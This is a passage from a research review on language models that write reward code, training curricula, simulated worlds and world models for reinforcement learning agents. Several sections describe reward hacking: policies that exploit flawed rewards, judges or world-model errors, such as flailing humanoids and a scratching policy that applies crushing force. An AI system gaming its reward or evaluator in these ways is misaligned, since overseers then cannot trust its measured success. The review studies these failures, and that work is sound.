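In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues gave the model the same advice, along with full documentation of the interface, on its first attempt. They ran the test ten times with each of three models: Haiku, Anthropic's larger Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every reward they trained with now used the interface correctly, so the earlier misreadings came more from the prompt than from any fixed limit of the models.

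| Model | Key and door 8×8, one attempt | With revision | KeyCorridor, one attempt | With revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

Revision raised the average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With only ten runs, this is weak evidence against revision. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, for example, revision improved four runs and left six unchanged. When only four runs differ, the lowest p-value the test can produce is 0.125, or 0.75 after correction, so the result could not have been significant even though every change was an improvement.

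A simpler loop, a small population search with Haiku, did about as well as revision with warnings. It kept the better of two rewards and had it revised twice using only the figures. With the same number of model calls and episodes, it averaged 98.4% on the 8×8 grid and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Both averages were slightly higher than those for revision with warnings, but again the differences could be due to chance.

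Warnings about reward hacking sometimes did harm. In a small test with three runs per task, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Running and hopping tasks have no point at which the agent succeeds, so the script recorded a success rate of zero and reported hacking in every round. Haiku responded by deleting useful parts of the reward.

### Forty policies per search

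*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, rebuilt 14 published methods within one program, BIRD, and compared six of them on equal terms. Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds, except for CARD, which is designed to use few resources and trains one policy at a time.

In one round of Eureka, on a task where a robot arm presses a button, Opus 5 wrote eight reward functions from the same prompt. All eight passed the checks for coding errors, but the success rates of the policies trained with them ranged from 0% to 89%.

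Picking the best of several attempts can hide a low average. If only one reward in four works, the chance that at least one of eight works is 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average model-written reward failed and that finding good ones took several runs. With enough runs, cheap language models could match larger ones.

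REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards in parallel, did best of the six methods in BIRD on three of the four sets of tasks. RDA, which uses a vision-language judge, did best on the humanoid set. The rest were hard to tell apart, except for CARD, which did worse, but by less than expected given that it uses a tenth of the training.

The researchers also tested 30 design choices, adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

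- showing the language model the last four turns of its work;
- summarising the feedback;
- using task success as the fitness function;
- keeping the policy from the point in training when it earned the most reward, instead of the final one.

Most of the other choices made no clear difference, including tips on reward engineering, the environment's source code and a larger population of surviving rewards. The count of four helpful choices may be slightly too high, since about one useless choice will look helpful by chance in 30 tests at the 95% level.

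Extra rounds of revision also had limited value. When Eureka wrote 16 rewards for each of ten robot-arm tasks, writing them all at once or over several rounds made little difference on seven tasks. A single round did worst on the other three: opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object. Revisions mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. They did not bring the rewards closer to the human-written ones, as measured by a distance that is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the robot-arm tasks, this distance stayed between 0.2 and 0.3. Over five rounds, the distance clearly fell in one of 40 combinations of method and task and clearly rose in ten.

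How much each step contributes therefore depends on how hard the task is. On an easy task, a strong model with good documentation may not need a loop, as DeepSeek's 99.5% suggests. On harder tasks, much of the gain comes from training policies with several rewards and keeping the best. This requires computing power and a fitness function, but no understanding of rewards. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, picking the best of three independent attempts raised Haiku's success from 58.3% to 92.3% on the 8×8 grid and from 31.2% to 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Revision seems to help most when the best first attempt still falls short.

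Part of the model's contribution may also come from memory. Both teams used public benchmarks and acknowledge that the language models' training data could have included them. The model's share of the contribution also changes with the search budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of searching for programs with language models on five optimisation tasks. On one task, the strategy that ranked worst with a single starting point ranked best with forty.

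### A recipe that never sees the score

To build a better method out of simple parts, the BIRD team then tested 24 variations of RDA on four robot-arm tasks, stopping when one beat RDA's success rate by 21 percentage points. That variation, ERA-U, adds five things to RDA. The language model describes the idea behind each reward before coding it, and the search keeps the policy checkpoint that earned the most reward. The judge receives numerical states as well as images, and gives graded scores. A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better.

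ERA-U ranks rewards by the judge's rating alone. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks them by the benchmark score. Over all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, although ERA-U's lead over REvolve was too small to be certain. ERA-U clearly beat most of the methods that used the benchmark score, even though it did not use that score itself.

The benchmark influenced ERA-U indirectly, because the researchers used success rates to choose among the 24 variations. But the two recipes kept their rankings when the team left out every task used in development, so the result does not come from tuning to particular tasks. A model's judgement can therefore replace a hand-written fitness function for many purposes, but this is useful only if the judgement, or the benchmark it agrees with, reflects what people want.

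### High scores and strange gaits

To check this, two members of the BIRD team rated 257 video clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether the robot completed the task and, except on one set of tasks, whether it did so in the way they expected (naturalness). On the robot-arm tasks, their completion ratings followed the benchmark score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot helps a patient with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid walks or crawls.

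Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots flailed wildly as they moved forward. On one Assistax task, a policy trained to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, even though at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. This would cause a real patient severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax measure based on human preferences.

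These are the worst cases. Of all the clips the raters scored highly for completion, 15% looked clearly unnatural. The raters were members of the team, and they agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about completion (0.83). For the humanoid clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, which left little room for disagreement.

Neither the ratings nor the benchmark scores were reliable on their own. On Assistax, the ratings were more generous than the benchmark scores because the camera was so far away that raters often could not see whether the tool was touching the patient. On video, a robot pressing too hard may also look much like one pressing gently.

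### Judges that miss the failure

Vision-language models also have difficulty judging whether a robot has completed a task. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recordings of robot arms attempting a task and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it identified correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

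The models did well when an object's movement showed the result. They performed close to chance when the result depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues also found a tendency in one model's written reasoning to read unclear evidence as success, which longer reasoning did not fix. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best model's score by only 2.3 percentage points.

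When most attempts fail, as they do early in a search, a judge with an accuracy of 0.77 can pass more failures than successes. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the judge is right 77% of the time about both successes and failures, it will pass 7.7 of every 100 attempts correctly and 20.7 wrongly, so only 27% of the attempts it passes are real successes. The 13 models did not include the strongest of late 2026, and all the recordings show arms at a table, so the figure may not hold for newer judges or other robots. In BIRD, Opus 5 rated poor policies about as accurately as the human raters did, but its average error almost doubled, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, for the policies with the highest benchmark scores.

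The danger grows when a policy trains directly on a judge's scores. *CriticHack* (Li et al., 2026) reports on a robot policy trained with Robometer, a model that scores camera recordings. The policy's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate at which it performed the right action on the wrong object, such as opening another drawer, rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own success signal did not significantly increase such errors. The usual checks would have missed the problem, because the policy was succeeding more often and Robometer still scored successes above failures overall.

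RDA and ERA-U put less optimization pressure on their judge, which only chooses among a few dozen policies trained on reward code. This may be why a fallible judge serves them fairly well. Even so, none of the methods in BIRD, including the two new recipes, produced policies that were consistently both successful and natural on the humanoid and care tasks.

### Human-written rewards have the same problem

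Language models are not to blame for all of this. People wrote the benchmark reward on which the nine humanoid policies scored so well, and BIRD demonstrates that this reward was at fault by testing two fixed programs that involved no learning. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

Success checks written by people can be just as faulty. Li and colleagues describe an audit that found 22 bugs in seven simulation benchmarks, including a check that accepted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. Corrections raised one method's success rate on a group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved the method from last place to first. Booth and colleagues' experiment showed that people make similar errors when writing rewards.

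Language models also make some errors that a person would be unlikely to make. Li and colleagues mention a generated reward for folding a chair that encouraged the robot to unfold it. A larger difference from human-written rewards is how the final reward is chosen. A person who writes a handful of rewards will usually watch the robot before settling on one. An automated search tries 40 or 400 and keeps the one that scores highest. The more rewards it tries, the more likely it is that the winner scored well because of a flaw in the measure used to compare them. The same search can do better with a person watching, as in Eureka's study of gaits.

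No one has yet measured how large this difference is. The raters in BIRD saw only policies from automated searches, so their ratings cannot show whether policies trained on human-written rewards would have looked better. The researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as language models get better at finding high-scoring rewards, unless the search also measures naturalness. They did not test this, because Opus 5 wrote every reward in their comparison.

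## Tasks and curricula written by language models

Language models can also create the world and the task, whereas in the experiments on reward code people had already built the world and chosen the task. The model writes a program that sets up a scene, defines a goal and checks for success, and a conventional physics simulator or game engine runs it.

The designer of a training curriculum has to invent tasks worth learning, such as crossing a bridge with gaps, and make sure they are solvable, so the gaps can't be wider than the robot can jump. The designer also has to decide when to train on each task, because a task that is too hard early in training may be trivial later.

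Systems differ in how many of these jobs they give to the language model. In *RoboGen* (2023), an early example, models propose a task and generate the scene and the training signal, and then the robot learns the skill. The policy's progress does not affect what the models generate next. Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, call this open-loop generation. In closed-loop generation, the results of training shape the next environment. Yeo and colleagues argue that open-loop generation is inefficient because many of the scenes may be too easy to teach anything. Their own closed-loop system rearranges furniture after a model studies a map of the robot's route, but they have not yet trained a robot in the rearranged scenes.

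### From an archive to a new task

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, gave all three jobs to language models. Their system trains a simulated robot that can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing. It keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions in words, and repeats this cycle:

1. A script picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, noting which of them the robot learned and which it failed.
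2. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and within reach.
3. A language model turns the description into Python code for the scene, the reward, the end of an episode and the success check. If the code does not run, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
4. A language model compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and the script discards it if it is not interestingly new.
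5. The script trains a policy on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already solved.
6. If the policy passes the success check, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the model revises the task, for example by simplifying the scene. After a set number of attempts, the task enters the archive as a failure.

In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The model then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. When the robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, later platform tasks did not involve pushing. When it failed an obstacle course, the model wrote another with fewer obstacles. By the end of the run, the robot had learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the filter had rejected one.

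The success check serves as a fitness function, but it is written by a language model and can be wrong. Fifty people judged whether robots had completed their tasks, and they agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time. Errors matter more here than in a search for a single reward, because later tasks build on whatever the archive records as learned.

The filter for interesting tasks comes from an earlier system, *OMNI* (2023). A policy could learn endless tasks that are hardly worth the effort, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. Attempts to define "interesting" with a formula had failed once a system optimised for the formula. OMNI uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, on the theory that a model trained on human writing has learned roughly what people find worthwhile.

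Faldor and colleagues tested one version of OMNI-EPIC without the archive and another without the interest filter. Both produced a narrower range of tasks, and fewer tasks that were new, solved and interesting. But a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting, so the second measure favours a system that has already used a similar judgement to filter its tasks. The measure of range avoids this problem, but it compares the tasks' descriptions and code rather than the movements they require.

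### Why tasks solved 0% or 100% of the time teach little

Learning algorithms such as PPO in effect compare the return from each attempt with the expected return, and make the actions in better-than-expected attempts more likely. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy that succeeds with probability p has an expected return of p. A success is then 1 − p above expectation and a failure is p below it.

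| Success rate | Success compared with expectation | Failure compared with expectation | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no successes | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | no failures | 0 |

At 0% and 100%, every attempt turns out exactly as expected, so the outcomes give the algorithm no basis for reinforcing one action over another. The last column is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p) and is greatest at 50%.

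An agent with a 0% success rate can still learn from a shaped reward, and a 50% success rate does not guarantee that there is anything to learn. If a coin toss decides whether the agent succeeds, the score p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, stays at its maximum however long the agent trains. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use this score to choose tasks in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* and acknowledge this weakness. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate changes, which would be zero for a coin toss.

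### Terrain that changes with the robot

*Eurekaverse* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied closed-loop generation to the Unitree Go1, the same four-legged robot as in DrEureka. People supplied the reward, and GPT-4o wrote only the obstacle courses. Each course is a short Python function that sets the height of the ground at every point and places eight waypoints. A script rejects courses with impossible heights.

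Eight policies train in parallel, each on its own set of courses. The script tests them all on every course generated so far, and the best policy usually becomes the starting point for the next round. GPT-4o receives the courses that policy trained on, with figures such as the largest height difference and the policy's success rate, and writes variations of each course. Five rounds take about 24 hours on eight GPUs and cost about $15 in calls to GPT-4o. Li and colleagues cite these figures to show that evaluating environments can take more resources than writing them, since it may require training a policy in them.

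On 20 simulated test courses that GPT-4o had not seen, the final policy reached nearly two more waypoints on average than a policy trained on human-designed terrain. It performed nearly as well as a policy trained on the test courses themselves. The real robot jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, more than its own length. It also climbed boxes more than 50 cm high, a 30-degree ramp, and a whole staircase. The policy trained on human-designed terrain damaged the robot on the ramp, so the researchers canceled the remaining trials.

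The comparison is between an adaptive curriculum and a fairly small, fixed set of human designs, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o designs better individual courses than people do. Liang and colleagues' other tests suggest that the adaptation mattered most. Policies did worse when they trained for the same time on only the first set of courses, only the last set, or a set written for maximum variety. In another test, GPT-4o had to make the courses harder each round without seeing any results. The policy improved at first, then got worse as the courses became too hard for it.

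In *EnvGen* (2024), the language model fills in the settings of an existing game instead of writing code. A small policy trains in these worlds and then plays the original game. The language model then adjusts the settings to give the policy more practice in its weaker skills. On the games Crafter and Heist, this worked better than training for longer in the original game. A policy with fewer than five million parameters outperformed an agent run by a language model, while using far fewer language model calls. Like a policy trained with reward code written by a language model, it can act without querying the model.

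### Dreaming in Code

Mitsides and colleagues extended this approach to Craftax, a harder game in which a player gathers materials, crafts tools and fights through dungeon floors. Policies tend to learn the early game quickly and then stall, because they rarely survive long enough to practise the later stages.

In Dreaming in Code, each level is a Python program that a language model writes and the Craftax engine runs. The program can place resources and enemies, give the player equipment, and change rules such as how much damage a blow does. It also sets a goal made up of the game's achievements. A script chooses an existing level to build on from those that the policy solves at least half the time and that have either no variations yet or only variations that the policy solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, levels with a higher p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate,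 are more likely to be chosen.

The language model receives a description of a level, the policy's success rate on that level and the policy's record in the ordinary game. It then writes a description of a new level and, in a second query, the level's code. A script discards programs that crash. A fifth of training takes place in the ordinary game so that the policy stays suited to it.

Craftax rewards simple actions such as eating and collecting wood, so a policy could ignore a level's goal and keep earning those rewards. The script would then record a low success rate and treat the level as too hard. Mitsides and colleagues therefore give a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the policy's recent average return in the ordinary game.

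One early level taught the policy to make iron armour by giving it ready-built workstations and plenty of materials. Once the policy did well, the language model wrote a version without this help. The average success rate across the training levels stayed near 50%.

The table shows the average return in the ordinary game after two billion training steps. The language model was one of three sizes of Qwen3, whose weights are public.

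| Curriculum | Average return |
|---|---|
| Dreaming in Code, 235 billion parameters | 48.55 |
| Same, but with the starting level chosen at random | 46.44 |
| 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model chooses goals but cannot change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary game only, no curriculum | 41.59 |
| Model sees no earlier levels or results | 41.12 |

When the model wrote levels from a description of the game alone, the policy did no better than with no curriculum. Choosing goals without changing the world helped only slightly. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the policy an easier version of what it needed to learn next, which required information about what the policy could already do.

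The largest difference, which the average also obscures, was in how often the policy defeated enemies. With the full system, it defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%, while no baseline defeated either. Choosing the starting level at random lowered the return by only about two points, but it cut these rates to 0.6% and 0.1%.

### The same game without a language model

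Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum*, kept the learner from Dreaming in Code and replaced the language model with fixed rules. Their program starts from a list of 147 practice tasks based on Craftax's achievements. It records the equipment and dungeon floor that the policy has reached during training, and uses these records to start practice further into the game. For tasks with adjustable difficulty, enemies and hunger become harsher when the policy succeeds about 85% of the time, and milder when it succeeds less than 40% of the time. Each task's score is

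p(1 − p) × R,

where R is larger if the task leads to valuable skills that the policy has not yet mastered.

Three runs averaged 46.70, compared with 41.91 for training on the ordinary game alone, and three further runs averaged 46.08. The policies in the first group defeated a gnome warrior in 20% of episodes, but only one of the three in the second group learned to do this reliably. Zhu and colleagues treat the 48.55 from Dreaming in Code as context rather than a direct comparison because the software and evaluation differed. Taken at face value, the rules added about five points and the largest language model added about seven.

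The rules contain much human knowledge, including the game's recipes and a map of how skills depend on each other. Zhu and colleagues say this knowledge replaces what a language model would supply. On Craftax, then, the model seems to save someone who knows the game from having to write the curriculum, which would help most in a game for which nobody has written any rules. Neither team has tested a second game. Dreaming in Code would also need a person to write an interface to each new game engine.

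Rules written by people can also hinder learning. In an earlier experiment, Zhu and colleagues had a language model with 14 billion parameters write the levels, and added rules to stop the policy practising skills before it was ready. One rule required a success rate of 30% on every prerequisite. Policies never entered the mines that often, so 27 of the game's 67 achievements stayed locked as practice targets. The average return hardly changed (44.6 with the rules and 44.5 without), but the rate of defeating gnome warriors was 2.3% with the rules and 16.7% without. Randomly shuffling the list of prerequisites restored the lost skills in all three runs.

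It is also unclear which of the final rules are needed. The average was still 45.14 with adaptive difficulty and recorded progress switched off, although one of the three policies did very well and the other two rarely won a fight in the mines. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their system with a much simpler curriculum that had the same starting help.

### Building worlds that work

Craftax already provides working rules and worlds, but in a three-dimensional simulator, a language model may have to build the whole scene. That scene can look plausible in a picture and still have a blocked door or a table floating above the floor.

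*SimWorld Studio* (2026) uses a coding agent, SimCoder, to build scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. After each change to an object, a program checks for objects that collide, lack support or are out of bounds. A vision-language model also compares screenshots with the request. In one example, SimCoder builds a maze from shipping containers, and the checks find five collisions and no clear path. SimCoder removes the surplus containers, then writes a general procedure for clearing mazes and saves it for later scenes.

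For navigation tasks, the engine rather than the language model ensures solvability. It computes a navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces on which a character can walk, and the start and goal are taken from connected parts of it. Scenes that Claude Opus 4.6 built from a text prompt scored 0.99 out of 1 for avoiding collisions but only 0.63 for matching the prompt. A general coding agent had an overall quality score of 0.16. Purpose-built tools raised it to 0.45, and the checks added another 0.10.

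When SimCoder adjusted the difficulty to the learner's results, the learner's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than with fixed environments and 40 points higher than with no training. The learner improved by accumulating written rules rather than by reinforcement learning, so the result supports adaptive curricula in general but doesn't show how much a policy trained by trial and error would gain.

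In *EnvDreamer*, Swain, Han and Torralba (2026) aimed to generate a large number of environments. Their system also plans a scene, turns the plan into Unreal code and revises the code until it passes automatic checks. It produced 20,000 indoor environments, most with three to six rooms. Each task comes with a success test and a list of things that must be present. If the task is to put a pizza on a plate and there is no plate, the system adds one. Swain and colleagues report that policies trained on these environments were competitive on several navigation and manipulation benchmarks. The collection is fixed, though, so the policy's progress does not affect which scenes the system writes.

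*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write whole games. A person names a game and describes how it works, and the model writes it as a single JavaScript file. A script checks that the game runs and that the same random actions produce the same images in two separate copies. Every game in the experiments passed on the first attempt, but a game could pass and still be impossible to win. A person therefore plays the game in a browser to find such faults and asks the model for changes.

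Truong and colleagues made copies of 24 well-known games and trained policies on them at about 1.07 million steps per second on one machine. They asked 20 people to play eight games for 100 seconds each. A trained policy reached the average human score on six of the eight. This took one million steps in a version of *Flappy Bird* and 81 million in *CoinRun*, a platform game. The experiment does not show whether the policies fell short on the other two because of the game or the learning algorithm.

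### How open-ended the tasks are

Researchers often describe this work as a step towards open-ended learning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

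- The sequence is novel if, for any t and any later item T, there is an even later item T′ that is harder to predict: L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- It is learnable if seeing more of the history makes an item easier to predict: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Random noise fails the second condition, because studying it does not make it easier to predict. A generator that keeps rearranging the same ten rooms fails the first, because the later layouts are no harder to predict than the earlier ones. The definition applies to an endless sequence, so no experiment can confirm that a system meets it. A long run can only show that the system's output has stayed novel so far.

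The runs have been short. In OMNI-EPIC, the number of new, solved and interesting tasks was still rising when the computing budget ran out, but the run described above had reached only 23 tasks. A longer run produced 200 tasks without training any policy, assuming the robot could learn them all, so it shows variety in the tasks but not in learned skills. Some of the 200 were similar, such as fetching an object outdoors, through connected rooms or between two levels. OMNI-EPIC also trains a separate policy for each task, so even the shorter runs don't show one policy becoming steadily more capable.

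Dreaming in Code gives better evidence of new skills, since a single policy learned to win fights that policies with ordinary training never learned to win. But the game's designers had already listed all of those skills as achievements, and the policy earned only about a fifth of the available points. Mitsides and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed game engine limits what the language model can invent. The model can rearrange the world and adjust the rules, but it cannot add a new kind of mechanic. Eurekaverse is even more limited, because every task consists of crossing terrain.

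So far, these systems have taught policies new skills within limits that people set in advance. Faldor and colleagues propose to remove these limits by letting the model modify simulators or write new ones, since Python can in principle express any environment that a computer can run. PlayTrain partly does this. Its model writes each game's rules as well as its levels, but the games are two-dimensional and a few hundred lines long, and a person chooses each one. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes a continuum from static models to fully open-ended ones, with many current systems in between. To move further along it, a system would have to write new mechanics, use the policy's results to choose among them, and run long enough to show whether the policy keeps learning new skills, and none of the systems described here does all three.

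## Training agents inside generated worlds

In the systems described so far, conventional software computed the result of each action. A language model might place the gaps in a bridge, but a physics engine determined whether the robot fell into one. A world model replaces that software by predicting the result of each action, and a policy can train on those predictions. Nobody then has to write a simulator, which would be very hard for an online shop or a city street. However, the predictions may follow the wrong rules in situations that nobody has checked.

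### Programs, words and pictures

A code world model is a program that a language model writes to reproduce how a world behaves. For the key-and-door robot, it might contain the rule that toggling a locked door while holding the key opens the door. WorldCoder (2024) has a language model write such a program in Python from a record of an agent's interactions, then revise the program when it doesn't match what the agent observed. The finished program runs without querying the language model again, and people can read and correct it.

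A language model can also make the predictions itself. It reads the history of an episode and the latest action, then writes the next state in words, such as the page an online shop would show after a search. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for text environments, divides the field into these two approaches. Direct prediction suits websites, whose responses are too varied for a short program, but every step requires a query to the model, and later predictions may contradict earlier ones, for example by describing a drawer as closed ten steps after the agent left it open.

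Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a video model that creates a world from a text prompt and then generates 24 frames a second in response to a player's movements. It has no explicit three-dimensional map (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025), so when a player returns to a place after a minute, the model has to use the frames it generated there earlier.

### The training loop

Training works as in an ordinary environment, except that each new state is a prediction:

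1. The policy receives a state and picks an action.
2. The world model predicts the next state from that action and the history.
3. The world model, a separate judge or a fixed formula assigns a reward.
4. After a batch of episodes, a learning algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.

Researchers need the real environment only to collect data for the world model and to test the finished policy. Training in a world model helps most where real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous.

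### How small errors grow

The model predicts each state from the one it predicted before, so errors carry forward. If it gets each step right with probability q, and errors are independent, an episode of N steps contains no errors with probability q^N.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | below 0.1% |

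Errors in quantities such as position can also compound. Suppose a model adds 1 mm of error to a rolling ball's position at every step. If the errors only add up, the ball is 10 cm out of place after 100 steps. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 5%, because a ball slightly off course hits bumps differently, the total is (1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1) / 0.05 mm, or about 2.6 metres.

Training makes this worse because it pushes the policy towards any error that increases its reward. Suppose the key-and-door robot passes through the locked door on 2% of attempts in a world model. A robot that walks into the door 50 times per episode would get through in 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of simulated episodes without looking for the key. In the real grid, it would never get through this way. A test of the model's average accuracy would probably miss the flaw, since few recorded episodes show a robot repeatedly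 walking into a door.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this form of reward hacking in *World Models* (2018), where they trained a policy to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a game. In early experiments, the policy learned to move in ways that stopped fireballs from forming. With the model's randomness turned down, the policy survived for about 2,100 steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, no better than acting at random. Turning the randomness up made the model's errors harder to exploit, and survival in the real game rose to about 1,100 steps.

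### Language models as text simulators

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can simulate five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), simple science experiments (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and imitated responses from software tools (StableToolBench). For each of the first four, they recorded GPT-4o acting in the real environment, including its failures, and fine-tuned small open models on 40,000 to 70,000 episodes. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 public one-step examples.

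The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the true next state word for word. To calculate the replay ratio, Li and colleagues had seven language models act inside the fine-tuned simulator, then repeated the same actions in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the models' success rate when acting directly in the real environment, averaged over the seven models.

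| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Replay ratio (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | not measured |

Fine-tuning mattered far more than model size. A seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the right data predicted every environment better than a much stronger general model. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the researchers also helped it by giving it a full description of the starting state, including things the acting model could not see. Accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 episodes in the first three environments but was still rising at 160,000 examples on StableToolBench.

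The replay ratios do not follow the formula for compounding errors. At 70.6% accuracy per step, only 3% of ten-step episodes in TextWorld would be free of errors, yet the replays succeeded 92% as often as direct play. One reason is that word-for-word matching is too strict, since the same room can be described in several ways. Many real errors presumably also have no bearing on the task, such as a wrong description of the wallpaper when the agent has to find a key.

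Results were worse on WebShop because the model had to invent search results. When simulated episodes began with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Occasional data from the real environment can therefore keep a simulation from diverging from it.

GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside the TextWorld simulator, but only 69% of those action sequences worked in the real game. The model had not been trained in the simulator, so it had not been rewarded for exploiting the simulator's faults. A policy trained there might find more of them.

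The simulators were also less reliable for weak agents, whose actions differed from those in the GPT-4o recordings. This is a problem for training because a new policy starts out weak. More varied data raised the replay ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 0.49, with 4,000 SciWorld episodes from GPT-4o alone, to 0.81, with 1,000 episodes from each of four models that did not include GPT-4o-mini.

Training on simulated experience improved agents' performance in the real environments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to imitate 1,000 successful episodes, either real or simulated. In SciWorld, the two kinds of data worked equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. In another experiment, they trained a model to predict the environment, then to imitate successful episodes, and then with reinforcement learning. It reached a higher success rate than a model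 that skipped learning to predict the environment.

Neither experiment trained a policy by trial and error inside the simulator. Imitating successful episodes is safer because a script can discard failures before training, and the policy does not explore the simulator, where it could learn to exploit mistakes. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train the simulators themselves, rewarding accurate predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which covers terminal output, tool responses and screen contents, cites earlier evidence that this method produces more faithful simulators than fine-tuning alone.

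### SIMA 2 and its Gemini teachers

SIMA 2 is a policy that plays three-dimensional games from the picture on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind built it by fine-tuning a small version of its language model Gemini, mainly on recordings of people playing, and then training it with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success could be checked automatically. People had suggested most of these tasks. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) then tested whether the policy could keep improving in an unfamiliar game without human demonstrations.

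Gemini has two further roles. As task setter, it proposes an instruction that the policy can probably carry out from its current position in the game. As judge, it scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100 against a written rubric, which covers whether the policy completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success. The researchers had adjusted the rubric so that its scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The task setter also receives the policy's results, so it can assign more practice in weak skills.

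The test game was ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. In the first experiment, people supplied a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 reached a score of 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for several hours. But the scores came from Gemini, the same judge that had guided the training. Such judges often err, so some of the gain may reflect behaviour that Gemini scores too highly.

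The second experiment added the task setter and used a measure that does not depend on the judge. A person instructed the trained policy step by step through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. The policy got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour, although it had learned the game only from its own attempts. The task setter had given it practice with ASKA's unusual crafting menu, which it could not use at first but learned to use.

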